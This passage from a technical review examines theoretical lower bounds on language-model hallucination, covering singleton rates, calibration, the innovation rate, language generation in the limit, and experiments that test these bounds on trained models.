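Only a very strong clue removes many errors. Even then, a base model may not get the full benefit, because pretraining teaches it to match probabilities rather than choose the likeliest answer. If a man has soup on 60 percent of days and each of four other lunches on 10 percent, always guessing soup is wrong 40 percent of the time. A model that names each lunch as often as he eats it is wrong 60 percent of the time, because it often names another lunch for a day when he had soup.

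Clues weaken the 2024 bound far more than they reduce the error rate. Kalai and Vempala's relaxed version multiplies the sparsity term by *r*. For birthdays at 90 percent confidence, clues that leave ten possible dates raise the term from about 8 percentage points to about 300, so the bound guarantees no minimum error rate, regardless of the singleton rate. The model in the table would still state falsehoods 18 percent of the time.

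The bound is fragile because *r* depends on the single most plausible unseen statement. One person with a known date of baptism raises *r* about as much as a whole parish of such people would, but hardly affects the model's error rate. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, the bound can be positive at 99 percent confidence only if every unseen statement has less than about one chance in 1,500 of being true. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that people with predictable lunches would make *r* too large for the bound to be useful.

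Weak clues matter less when statements are detailed. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth, an *r* of 36.5 makes the sparsity term only 1.1 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. But if someone's habit gave one detailed account of their lunch a one-in-ten chance of being true, *r* would be about 100,000 and the bound would again be useless.

The 2025 theorem doesn't use *r*. It applies directly to the baptism example because each question can have its own list of equally likely answers. With ten dates on every list, nine are wrong, so the term for the number of wrong answers rises from 0.55 points to 2/9, or 22 points, which is enough by itself to cancel a singleton rate of 20 percent. In a large sample, the calibrated model that stores every answer would have an error rate of at most about 18 percent, as in the table.

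Das and Srivastava prove other bounds, which start from how often a model writes statements that are not in its corpus. In these bounds, *r* affects the confidence. For birthdays without clues, one of their guarantees that a model will state some falsehoods has at most about a 1 in 364 chance of failing. With ten possible dates, that limit rises to about 1 in 10.

### Room for discoveries

Strict regularity allows almost no discoveries, so Uzunoglu and colleagues instead divide all statements into three bands. The first contains everything in the corpus. The second, the frontier, contains candidates that the corpus makes plausible but does not settle, and each is true with a probability between α and β. The third contains everything else, and regularity still holds there.

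They count any true statement on the frontier as a discovery, and their first result concerns how many falsehoods come with each one. Suppose a model gives the frontier a total probability of *f*, and let γ be the average chance that a candidate it writes is true. The expected probability of writing a discovery is then *f*γ, and that of writing a false candidate is *f*(1 − γ). The *f* cancels when one divides the first by the second. Since γ must lie between α and β,

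α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected false candidates ≤ β/(1 − β).

If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each false candidate. In the baptism example, α and β are both 1/10, so it gets one birthday right for every nine it gets wrong. A model can improve its ratio of discoveries to false candidates by choosing likelier candidates, but no learning method can exceed β/(1 − β). This ratio excludes any falsehoods the model writes outside the frontier.

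Uzunoglu and colleagues then bound discoveries from both sides with the singleton rate. They assume that no group of equally probable statements contains both a candidate and something from the corpus. With a probability of at least 1 − δ for each bound,

expected discoveries ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ)/*n*)),

expected discoveries ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)).

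The new quantity ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. As in the 2024 proof, a calibrated model gives unseen statements a total probability close to the singleton rate. At least a share 1 − ρ of that probability, and at most all of it, goes to the frontier, where a share between α and β is true.

With a singleton rate of 20 percent, α at 0.1, β and ρ both at 0.5, no miscalibration and a very large corpus, discoveries make up between 1 and 10 percent of what the model writes. Unseen statements make up 20 percent, so at least half of them are false.

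A high singleton rate doesn't guarantee discoveries. If the corpus lists only unrelated birthdays, there is no frontier, ρ is 1 and the lower bound is zero. The upper bound limits how much of a calibrated model's free writing can be new and true, but not what the same model might find if asked only for new candidates, which is how scientists would normally use a model.

### Tests in materials science and genomics

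Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between singletons and discoveries. They further trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points.

In the materials task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's geometry that omitted which atom was where. It had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. Both models' pretraining data end before either date. For each singleton rate, the researchers drew three sets of 10,000 examples for a first stage of training and another 4,000 for a second. The second stage also included written reasoning by Claude Opus 5, a larger model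 that had seen the answers to these training examples.

In the genomics task, the model received a 200-base stretch of DNA and a desired change in its activity in three types of human cell, and had to find the single edit that produced this change. Training used sets of 20,000 examples and then 4,000, and the test examples were held out at random from the same dataset.

Both models recovered more of the correct answers when they had trained on more singletons, in both tasks and after both stages. After the second stage, gpt-oss-20b named the right material within 16 attempts in 21.3 percent of cases when no examples were singletons, 22.5 percent when half were, and 27.8 percent when all were. The gain of 6.5 points between none and all has a standard error of 1.1.

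The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **The crystal description.** It came from the very material that the model had to name, which a real discoverer wouldn't have. Without it, the success rate was lower but rose by about the same amount, from 13.9 to 20.6 percent.
- **Reasoning effort.** Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer raised its success rate at every singleton rate but didn't remove the trend.
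- **Repeated training.** Going through the second-stage data three or five times instead of once removed the trend. Miscalibration then grew with the singleton rate, which the theory predicts should weaken the link.
- **Variety.** Sets with more singletons usually cover more combinations of elements. The researchers therefore fixed the number of combinations at 5,000 in 10,000 examples and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 40 percent. Discoveries still increased.
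- **Other fields.** Adding genomics singletons to materials data generally helped with materials, though unevenly. Training on genomics alone led to far fewer discoveries of materials, with no trend.

Even with variety controlled, the models might have benefited from seeing more examples of some combinations. With 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations, each combination has two examples when there are no singletons. At a singleton rate of 40 percent, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. This experiment can't separate the effect of those extra examples from the effect of the singletons.

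The experiments also differ from the theorems. The theorems count individual statements, but a singleton in the materials task is a combination of elements that occurs once. One combination can cover several materials, as hydrogen and oxygen cover both water and hydrogen peroxide. The theorems also rely on a random sample, whereas the researchers selected examples to reach each singleton rate. Both models had already learned some chemistry in pretraining, which helps explain how a model could find a fifth of the materials after further training that included no singletons.

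The main test doesn't show the mechanism in the theorems either. If a higher singleton rate leads to more discoveries because the model writes more unseen statements, unseen output should rise with the rate. On the new materials, it stayed at 98 to 99 percent at every singleton rate, and the models got more of it right as the rate rose. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the 2024 and 2025 materials, since the theorems apply only to the source of the training data. Their smaller test of gpt-oss-20b, on unused materials from the 2024 snapshot, supports the theory better than the main result does, because unseen output rose with the singleton rate, along with both discoveries and falsehoods.

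In all these tests, only an exact match with the recorded answer counts as a discovery. Some of the formulas counted as false may therefore be real materials that nobody has recorded. The researchers also had no good way to estimate α and β, so they could check the direction of the trend but not the size of the bounds.

Another of their tests shows how clues narrow a model's guesses. With all the information in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b's 16 attempts included at most 13.7 different formulas on average, and it found the right one in 27.8 percent of cases. When the prompt gave only the elements, it found the right formula in 13.9 percent. When the researchers added Claude's full written reasoning, which Claude had written knowing the answer, success rose to 97.3 percent and the attempts included 1.4 different formulas on average.

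### How many facts are arbitrary?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of real facts is arbitrary. The share would depend on what else the learner has seen, since a birthday is arbitrary given only a name but much less so given a baptism date. It would also depend on the learner, because a better one may find patterns that others miss.

The evidence is indirect. The filter for revealing names removed about a fifth of LAMA's questions, but it checked for only a few kinds of clue, so the remaining questions aren't necessarily arbitrary. *RulE* (2022) offers a broader measure for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. It calculates the share of links that belong to a closed loop. For example, if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, a link recording Ann as Carl's grandmother closes a loop, and a rule could have predicted it. By this measure,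 graphs of family relations and medical terms are more predictable than graphs of general facts. But a loop shows only that a rule might exist, so the measure doesn't show how many facts a learner could infer.

Such databases also contain only what somebody chose to record. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) notes that we usually don't know what proportion of real-world facts they cover, and that 69 to 99 percent of the entries in popular ones lack at least one property that similar entries have. They mostly omit facts about lunches and other unremarkable events, to which the bounds are most likely to apply. Researchers have also tested the bounds on made-up biographies, but as Das and Srivastava observe, these lack structure, so they give a model no clues to facts outside its training data.

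## Can a model avoid the errors by giving up calibration?

It can, and models that never state a falsehood are easy to build. One such model only repeats an error-free corpus, and another always answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful one that combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers. It can give answers on the list, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

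This model, like the other two, is consistent with the theorems because it is miscalibrated. It declines far more often than the source. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". That conclusion depends on how developers train base models, since the theorems refer only to calibration, which pretraining encourages. For a sufficiently miscalibrated base model, the bounds for arbitrary facts would not guarantee any errors.

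Few real models avoid falsehoods completely. Kalai and Vempala point out that language models commonly give every string of text a positive probability, so they have some chance of writing any falsehood. That chance could be one in a trillion, so the important question is how often a model errs.

### Miscalibration helps only if it stops a model from saying new things

Giving up calibration can also make a model worse. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten statements about A to F, the population is 1,000 people and the missing mass is exactly 40 percent. The calibrated model that stores everything writes unseen statements 40 percent of the time, and 39.9 percent of its output is false. It would make no errors if we changed it to never write unseen statements, but 79.8 percent of its output would be false if we changed it to write them 80 percent of the time. Both changes make the model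 miscalibrated by 40 percentage points.

Das and Srivastava propose the innovation rate as the simplest property that forces a model to state falsehoods. It is the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, written *g*(*U*), where *g* is the model's distribution and *U* is the set of unseen statements. If the training data contains no errors, a model with an innovation rate of zero can't state a falsehood, because it only repeats statements from that data.

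For the converse, they assume sparsity and the first half of regularity, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. As before, the probability *q* that a given unseen statement is true is at most *K*/|*U*|, where *K* is the largest possible number of truths. The expected probability that the model gives to unseen truths is then

Σ *g*(*y*) × *q*, summed over the unseen statements *y*,

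= *q* × *g*(*U*)

≤ (*K*/|*U*|) × *g*(*U*).

The rest of *g*(*U*) goes to false statements. In the example, *K* is 1,000 and |*U*| is 364,994, so on average at least 99.7 percent of what any model writes outside its corpus is false, whichever unseen statements it prefers.

This argument doesn't use calibration, which matters only because it forces a model to generate statements outside its corpus. A calibrated model gives each statement the average source probability of its group, and that average is above zero if the group contains a true statement missing from the corpus. So if the missing mass is positive, a calibrated model must have a positive innovation rate, and most of the statements it generates outside its corpus will be false. Miscalibration prevents errors only to the extent that it lowers the innovation rate.

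The calculator correctly produces sums that no corpus contains. It is only an apparent exception, because sums are systematic facts and regularity doesn't hold for them.

The innovation rate is also easier to measure than the quantities in the 2024 bound. Miscalibration and the missing mass depend on the unknown source, but a developer can estimate the innovation rate by generating statements and checking which are absent from the training data. A literal comparison counts a reworded fact as new, so Das and Srivastava also tried a version that ignores statements very close in meaning to something in the training data.

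### How certain the errors are

The figure of 99.7 percent is an average over the worlds that could have produced the corpus. For a guarantee that holds in nearly all of them, Das and Srivastava use Markov's inequality, as Kalai and Vempala did. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ can be any number between *K*/|*U*| and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ *g*(*U*) × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|)).

Here the allowance for lucky guesses is a fraction of the innovation rate, whereas in the 2024 bound it is a fixed number of percentage points (82 for birthdays at 99 percent confidence).

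As δ approaches *K*/|*U*|, this bound also falls to zero. Das and Srivastava therefore prove another one, which holds with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|:

hallucination rate ≥ *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1).

The proof has two cases, depending on how much probability the model gives its most probable unseen statement. If this is at most *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), the unseen truths, of which there are at most *K*, together hold at most *K*/(*K* + 1) of the innovation rate *g*(*U*). The remainder, at least *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), must be on falsehoods. If the most probable unseen statement has more than *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), that statement alone is false with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|.

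The table applies the bounds to the example, for any model with an innovation rate of 40 percent.

| Confidence | Bound used | Minimum hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Markov | 38.9% |
| 99% | Markov | 29.0% |
| 99.5% | Markov | 18.1% |
| 99.7% | High-confidence | 0.04% |

The last figure is so low because the proof allows for an extremely lucky model, for which all 1,000 truths are unseen and each has as much probability as the first case permits. The high-confidence bound therefore shows that a model which innovates will almost certainly state some falsehoods, but it gives very little information about how many. We already knew that an ordinary neural network would state some, because it gives every string a positive probability, so the Markov bound is more informative.

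### Why the size of the corpus drops out

Under the same assumptions, the weaker 2024 bound subtracts a term that grows with the number of documents, so it might seem that enough data would eliminate the errors. Kalai and Vempala could avoid this only by also assuming the second half of regularity, which is that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in the source.

Das and Srivastava don't need that assumption because they start from the innovation rate, which is fixed once the model exists. A model that writes unseen statements 40 percent of the time has the same guarantee whether it learned from a thousand documents or a billion. More data can still reduce errors by shrinking the missing mass, which lets a calibrated model write unseen statements less often.

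The difficulty returns when they connect the innovation rate to the missing mass. A calibrated model might put one unseen truth in a group with nearly all the truths it has seen. Sharing the group's probability equally could then leave the unseen truth with a tiny part of its own. Das and Srivastava show that at least 1/(*K* + 1) of the missing mass survives this averaging:

*g*(*U*) ≥ missing mass/(*K* + 1) − miscalibration.

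With 1,000 people and a missing mass of 40 percent, this guarantees an innovation rate of only 0.04 percent, even for a perfectly calibrated model. At 99 percent confidence, the minimum hallucination rate is about 0.013 percent, and a miscalibration of 0.02 percentage points cancels it. Without the second half of regularity, the argument still proves that calibrated models err, but not that they err at a rate close to the missing mass.

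### How much must a truthful model leave unsaid?

A model that never says anything new is of limited use, so another line of theory asks whether a model can produce new statements, avoid falsehoods and still cover everything that is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) started this work in *Language Generation in the Limit* with a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as a set of true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string from the same language that the adversary hasn't revealed. The generator is never told whether it was right, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

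Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list, meaning a list whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that for many such lists, no algorithm can identify which language the adversary picked.

For example, suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. If the lowest number so far is −5, the language might start at −5, start lower, or include all the integers. In every case, the generator can give a valid answer by naming a number higher than any it has seen. But it will then never name a number below those it has seen, even if many of them are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed the same tension in their general algorithm, which stays valid by generating from ever narrower parts of the language. They left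 open whether validity and breadth are compatible.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that validity and full breadth are incompatible for most lists of languages. A generator has full breadth if it could eventually produce every unseen string in the language. In their version, the examples come at random from a distribution that can produce every string in the language and no others. They proved that no model in a broad class can combine full breadth with validity if the language is impossible to identify. The class includes every model that writes one token at a time, and later work extended the result beyond it.

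The integers show why, at least when an adversary chooses the order. Suppose a generator had both properties. If the language is the integers from −5 upwards, the generator's range must eventually settle on exactly the unseen ones. An adversary can wait for that moment, reveal −6, wait for the range to settle again, reveal −7, and continue forever. The language is then all the integers, and the generator's range has been too narrow infinitely often.

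Kalavasis and colleagues show that full breadth and validity are compatible for every countable list if the model is trained on labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings. They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, from which a model can learn what is false.

These results do not depend on rarity. The distribution can have any shape, and the definitions concern whether a model could ever write something, not how often it does. A model that states one falsehood in a trillion fails the test, just as one that is usually wrong does. This makes the result easy to overstate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) groups it with the calibration and computability results as a "theoretical ceiling". The paper describes it as proof that lowering the hallucination rate below a critical threshold requires a drastic loss of diversity,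 but the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues contains no such threshold.

The loss of breadth need not be drastic either. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, gave an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a positive fraction of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, report that they have since raised the guaranteed fraction to one half, the best possible in general. Even a generator that knew the language could do no better by this measure in the worst case, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings first.

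But a generator that covers half of a language overall could still miss whole topics. The 2026 paper therefore measures coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. When the strings lie along a line, the best guaranteed coverage depends on the list of possible languages and can take any value from zero to one half. In two or more dimensions, better coverage of one possible language may require worse coverage of another.

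All these positive results require a countable list. The possible birthday assignments for an endless supply of people can't be put in such a list, because there are uncountably many. An adversary can then make every new statement false. Whenever the generator names a date for someone whose birthday hasn't been revealed, the adversary rules that date out, and it reveals the person's birthday before the generator has tried the last remaining date. As under regularity, the birthdays already revealed give no information about the others.

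Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied uncountable collections of languages, allowing a generator to keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For some collections, an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from producing even one correct string. For every error rate above zero and up to 100 percent, they also found a collection for which some algorithm can achieve that rate but none can achieve a lower one. Like the results for calibrated models, these are lower bounds on an error rate, but they come from the variety of possible languages and don't depend on how often a fact appears in the training data.

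### Errors that no computer can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from the limits of computation. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output and that a language model is a program that always finishes. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

Their proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. For any set of models that a program can list, they number every stage of every model's training as if it were a separate model, and they number the questions too. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each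 question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that question's number, model 10 is wrong on question 10 and every later one, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

The proof doesn't depend on rarity or calibration, and it holds however much training data a model has. But it constructs the truth specifically to defeat the models, so it shows only that each model errs in some possible world, not how it will do in ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list real tasks that are too hard for existing models. One is writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, where the number of steps grows exponentially with *n*. Recalling a birthday requires no such computation, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computing ability.

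The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, because it differs from the correct output. In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets facts from outside its training examples, such as from a database. Their disagreement with Kalai and colleagues over whether hallucination is inevitable is therefore partly about what counts as a hallucination.

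Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. They strengthen the theorem by constructing a single truth on which every possible model errs infinitely often. But infinitely many questions can have very little probability in total. If users ask about the number 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model could be wrong about every number above 20 without anyone noticing, because those numbers together come up only about once in a million questions.

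Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and whatever people ask. The method needs enough training examples, all correct and drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. Their method, the Rote Memorizer, stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. This works because every question has finite length, so nearly all the probability lies on questions below some length. There are only finitely many of those, so a large enough sample will include nearly all the ones people are likely to ask.

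Rarity is central to this reply, though it plays no part in the diagonal argument. The Rote Memorizer can err only on questions absent from its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. The theorem is essentially that the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. It doesn't conflict with the bounds for calibrated models, which apply to a corpus that still has a substantial missing mass. Kalai and Vempala draw that corpus from the true source, and the only mismatch is that a finite sample omits some facts. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly set their result aside as one about training data that differ in distribution from the real world.

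The Rote Memorizer may have to see most of the possible strings, and there are more than 10^42 strings of up to 30 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about language, no method can avoid needing data that grows exponentially with string length. If the sample is too small, for every learner there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions that make it wrong at least half the time on average. The proof uses at least twice as many equally likely questions as there are training examples, with answers that follow no pattern the learner could rely on. The learner makes errors for the same reason that a model makes errors about birthdays it hasn't seen. Suzuki and colleagues don't conclude that real models need this much data, since real language has patterns a model can learn.

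## Do trained models behave as the bounds predict?

Checking the bounds directly requires knowing every true statement and how often the source produces it. Nobody knows this for the web, so Kalai and Vempala suggested artificial settings in which each fact has one standard wording. Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first such experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They varied the singleton rate of the training data and measured how often the trained models stated falsehoods. PNAS published the paper in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers.

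### Film facts in a bigram model

The first experiments used facts from IMDb, a film database. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times and drew 10,000 training examples from the resulting pool. The numbers of copies came from Pareto distributions, which are long-tailed distributions whose shape they could adjust to set the singleton rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

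Researchers trained bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model wrote 10,000 lists, and any list that was not a true fact counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 percent when the training data had no singletons (facts that appear only once) to about 50 percent when every example was one.

This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. The bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so if miscalibration rises by half a point for every point of the singleton rate, the bound rises by only half a point. If miscalibration had stayed near zero, the hallucination rate would have had to rise almost point for point with the singleton rate. With 10,000 examples, the bound's sampling term is about 6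 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. So if a model hallucinates 50 percent of the time at a singleton rate of 100 percent, miscalibration and the sparsity term must add up to at least 44 points.

Such a large gap is plausible for a bigram model. When every example is a singleton, the missing mass is close to 100 percent, so a calibrated model would almost never repeat its training data. A bigram model chooses each item based on the pairs it has counted, so after a rare name it often reproduces a complete training example. Half of its output was true, and it presumably copied most of that from the training data.

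The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the relationship but is a weak test of its size. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and don't check the inequality itself, because the numerical relationship between the three quantities varied with the model type and the data.

Some of the falsehoods also occur because a bigram model can't represent the pattern. It chooses the year from the genre alone, so it can give one drama the year of another even if both films appear many times in the data. The trigram model that can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" errs for the same reason. Miao and Kearns report that models that use more of the preceding text hallucinate less but show the same relationship.

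### Biographies in fine-tuned language models

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) four neural networks, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. All had fewer than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They generated 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, date of birth, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and wrote them using four templates. From these they drew training sets of 10,000 examples with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent.

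With fewer singletons, the models hallucinated less when writing freely. They also learned faster and were more accurate at completing sentences, such as one giving a person's birthday. In the discovery experiments of Uzunoglu and colleagues, a model with 20 billion parameters also produced more falsehoods as the singleton rate rose.

The theorem predicts this trend, but so does the simpler explanation that the models memorized the biographies better. Because the size of the training set was fixed, a lower singleton rate meant fewer distinct biographies to memorize, each repeated more often. The hallucination rate counts both garbled versions of training biographies and invented people, so it doesn't show how many errors concerned facts the model had never seen. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the missing mass while keeping the number of repetitions of each seen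 biography fixed.

Miao and Kearns say that singletons are the facts most vulnerable to hallucination because the model has seen them only once. The theorem doesn't imply this, since it explains errors about facts the model never saw.

### Making a model overconfident on purpose

According to the bound, a model can hallucinate much less than the singleton rate only if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns therefore deliberately induced miscalibration by repeating a small share of the training examples. They held the singleton rate fixed by counting singletons before the repetition.

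In one experiment with T5-Small, the smallest of the four models, the singleton rate was 27.65 percent. Training was normal for the first two-thirds, and then 5 percent of the examples each appeared ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. Accuracy on prompted questions ended about where it was before the repetition, but it would have kept improving slightly without it.

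The repeated examples' larger share of the training data could account for much of this fall. Repetition raised the share of those 500 examples from 5 percent to about 34 percent (5,000 out of 14,500). If the model wrote about those people that often, always correctly, and was as unreliable as before about everyone else, its hallucination rate would fall by about a third. Miao and Kearns offer a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to ones the model has learned well.

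The model thus makes fewer errors because it generates the same statements more often. Repeating some facts in training may also make a model mention them too often. Miao and Kearns compare this risk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that constantly mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

The effect also depended on the timing and on the type of model:

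| Model | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | Hallucination fell by about 40% | Little change | Little change |
| T5-Large | Hallucination fell | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and Large | Hallucination rose | Hallucination fell by 8–10% | Little change |

T5 has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, whereas GPT-2 has a single part that predicts each token from the ones before it. Miao and Kearns suggest that this difference explains the results, but they didn't test the idea. The theorem doesn't explain them either. It implies that a model with an error rate well below the singleton rate must be miscalibrated, but not that a miscalibrated model will have such a low error rate. Most current language models share GPT-2's basic design, so its reduction of 8 to 10 percent is probably a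 better guide to them than T5's 40 percent.

Miao and Kearns had already tried repetition on bigram models. With 5,000 training examples, adding one extra copy of each of 312 examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The drop is surprisingly large, since the extra copies raise those examples' share of the data only from about 6 to 12 percent. In describing their method, they also write that hallucination rises at first, which conflicts with their results. Repeating every example had no effect, as expected, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

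Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound for real corpora, where nobody knows the source's probabilities. It replaces miscalibration with a measure of how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training sample. But a model that recites its corpus is a counterexample. It matches the training sample exactly, so this measure is zero, and for a large sample the formula implies a hallucination rate close to the singleton rate, but the model never produces a falsehood. The proof sketch doesn't account for how a trained model's groups of similarly probable statements depend on the sample. This problem doesn't affect the experiments, because Miao and Kearns knew the source and could calculate the true miscalibration.

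### Should developers keep duplicates?

Miao and Kearns use their results to challenge the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. Developers remove them mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones.

The experiments show only that repeating a random selection of correct statements reduced hallucination. Duplicates on the web are whatever people happened to copy, including mistakes. Copies also lower the singleton rate without adding facts, as in the earlier example of the ten duplicated birthday statements. A developer could remove the accidental duplicates and then repeat a chosen set of examples. Miao and Kearns leave open whether this would harm a model's ability to learn rules, such as those of arithmetic.

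### Are base models calibrated in the sense the theorems need?

The bounds matter for real models only if pretraining makes those models nearly calibrated. For some time, the usual evidence that it does was OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4. Those charts measured calibration on a multiple-choice exam, which Kalai and Vempala noted is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Apple researchers tested whether models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70 percent of the questions where its confidence is 70 percent.

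The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, a trivia quiz and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a word or a sentence. Their calibration didn't depend noticeably on size or accuracy. Many of the post-trained versions were overconfident.

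A well-calibrated model can still make frequent errors. If its most common answer to a question makes up 20 percent of its responses, the correct answer makes up at most 20 percent, so at least 80 percent are wrong or abstentions. A calibrated base model that is unsure of a fact will therefore usually state something false if it doesn't abstain.

Like Kalai and colleagues, the researchers argue that pretraining should already have made any easy adjustment that would reduce the loss. But a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. The researchers therefore expected step-by-step reasoning to upset calibration, because the model can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. It did on the mathematics problems, where base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer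 was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of their responses.

Researchers tested the explanation further by training small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

These experiments don't measure the quantities in the theorems. They compare only the most common answer with the truth, whereas the 2025 theorem's δ concerns all the responses to which the model gives more than a threshold probability. Suppose that, for each person's birthday, a model gives one date a probability of 51 percent and another date 49 percent. If the first date is right for 51 percent of people and the second is never right, the model is perfectly calibrated by Apple's test. But both probabilities exceed the threshold of 1/364, so the model gives the responses above the threshold a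 total probability of 100 percent. If the source always answers correctly, it gives them an average total of 51 percent, so δ is 49 percentage points.

Pretraining is unlikely to produce a model like this, because moving probability away from the second date would greatly reduce its loss. The example shows only that Apple's results don't determine δ. They also don't determine the miscalibration in the 2024 theorem, which covers everything a model might write without a prompt. The four sets of questions were also not random samples from the models' training data. The results are good evidence that pretraining produces calibration in general, but it is still unknown whether the remaining gap for rare facts is one percentage point or ten.

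Apple's explanation may also partly account for the large miscalibration in Miao and Kearns's bigram experiments. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. A bigram model built from raw counts has no such check. It fits its sample as closely as it can and gives zero probability to any pair of items that isn't in the sample.

### Has anyone measured the singleton rate of a real corpus?

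No published study appears to report the singleton rate for any kind of fact in a real pretraining corpus, or to compare such a rate with a model's errors. The 20 percent in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example is hypothetical. Uzunoglu and colleagues list how the singleton rate changes between pretraining and later training as future work.

Researchers have estimated how often chosen facts occur in a corpus and compared these counts with a model's accuracy. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) did this for English Wikipedia, counting a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. They trained eight small models on the same text and gave them a multiple-choice test. The models answered 26 to 33 percent of questions correctly when the fact had fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79 to 89 percent when it had more. *Tracing Multilingual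 Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that models were more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and that this link appeared early in pretraining.

The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results implies an accuracy of about 12 percent for facts with no matching sentences and 17 to 19 percent for facts with one. Either these models stored few of the facts they had seen once, or many of the matching sentences didn't state the fact. The method can't distinguish these explanations, because a sentence can mention Boeing and one of its aircraft without saying that Boeing built it.

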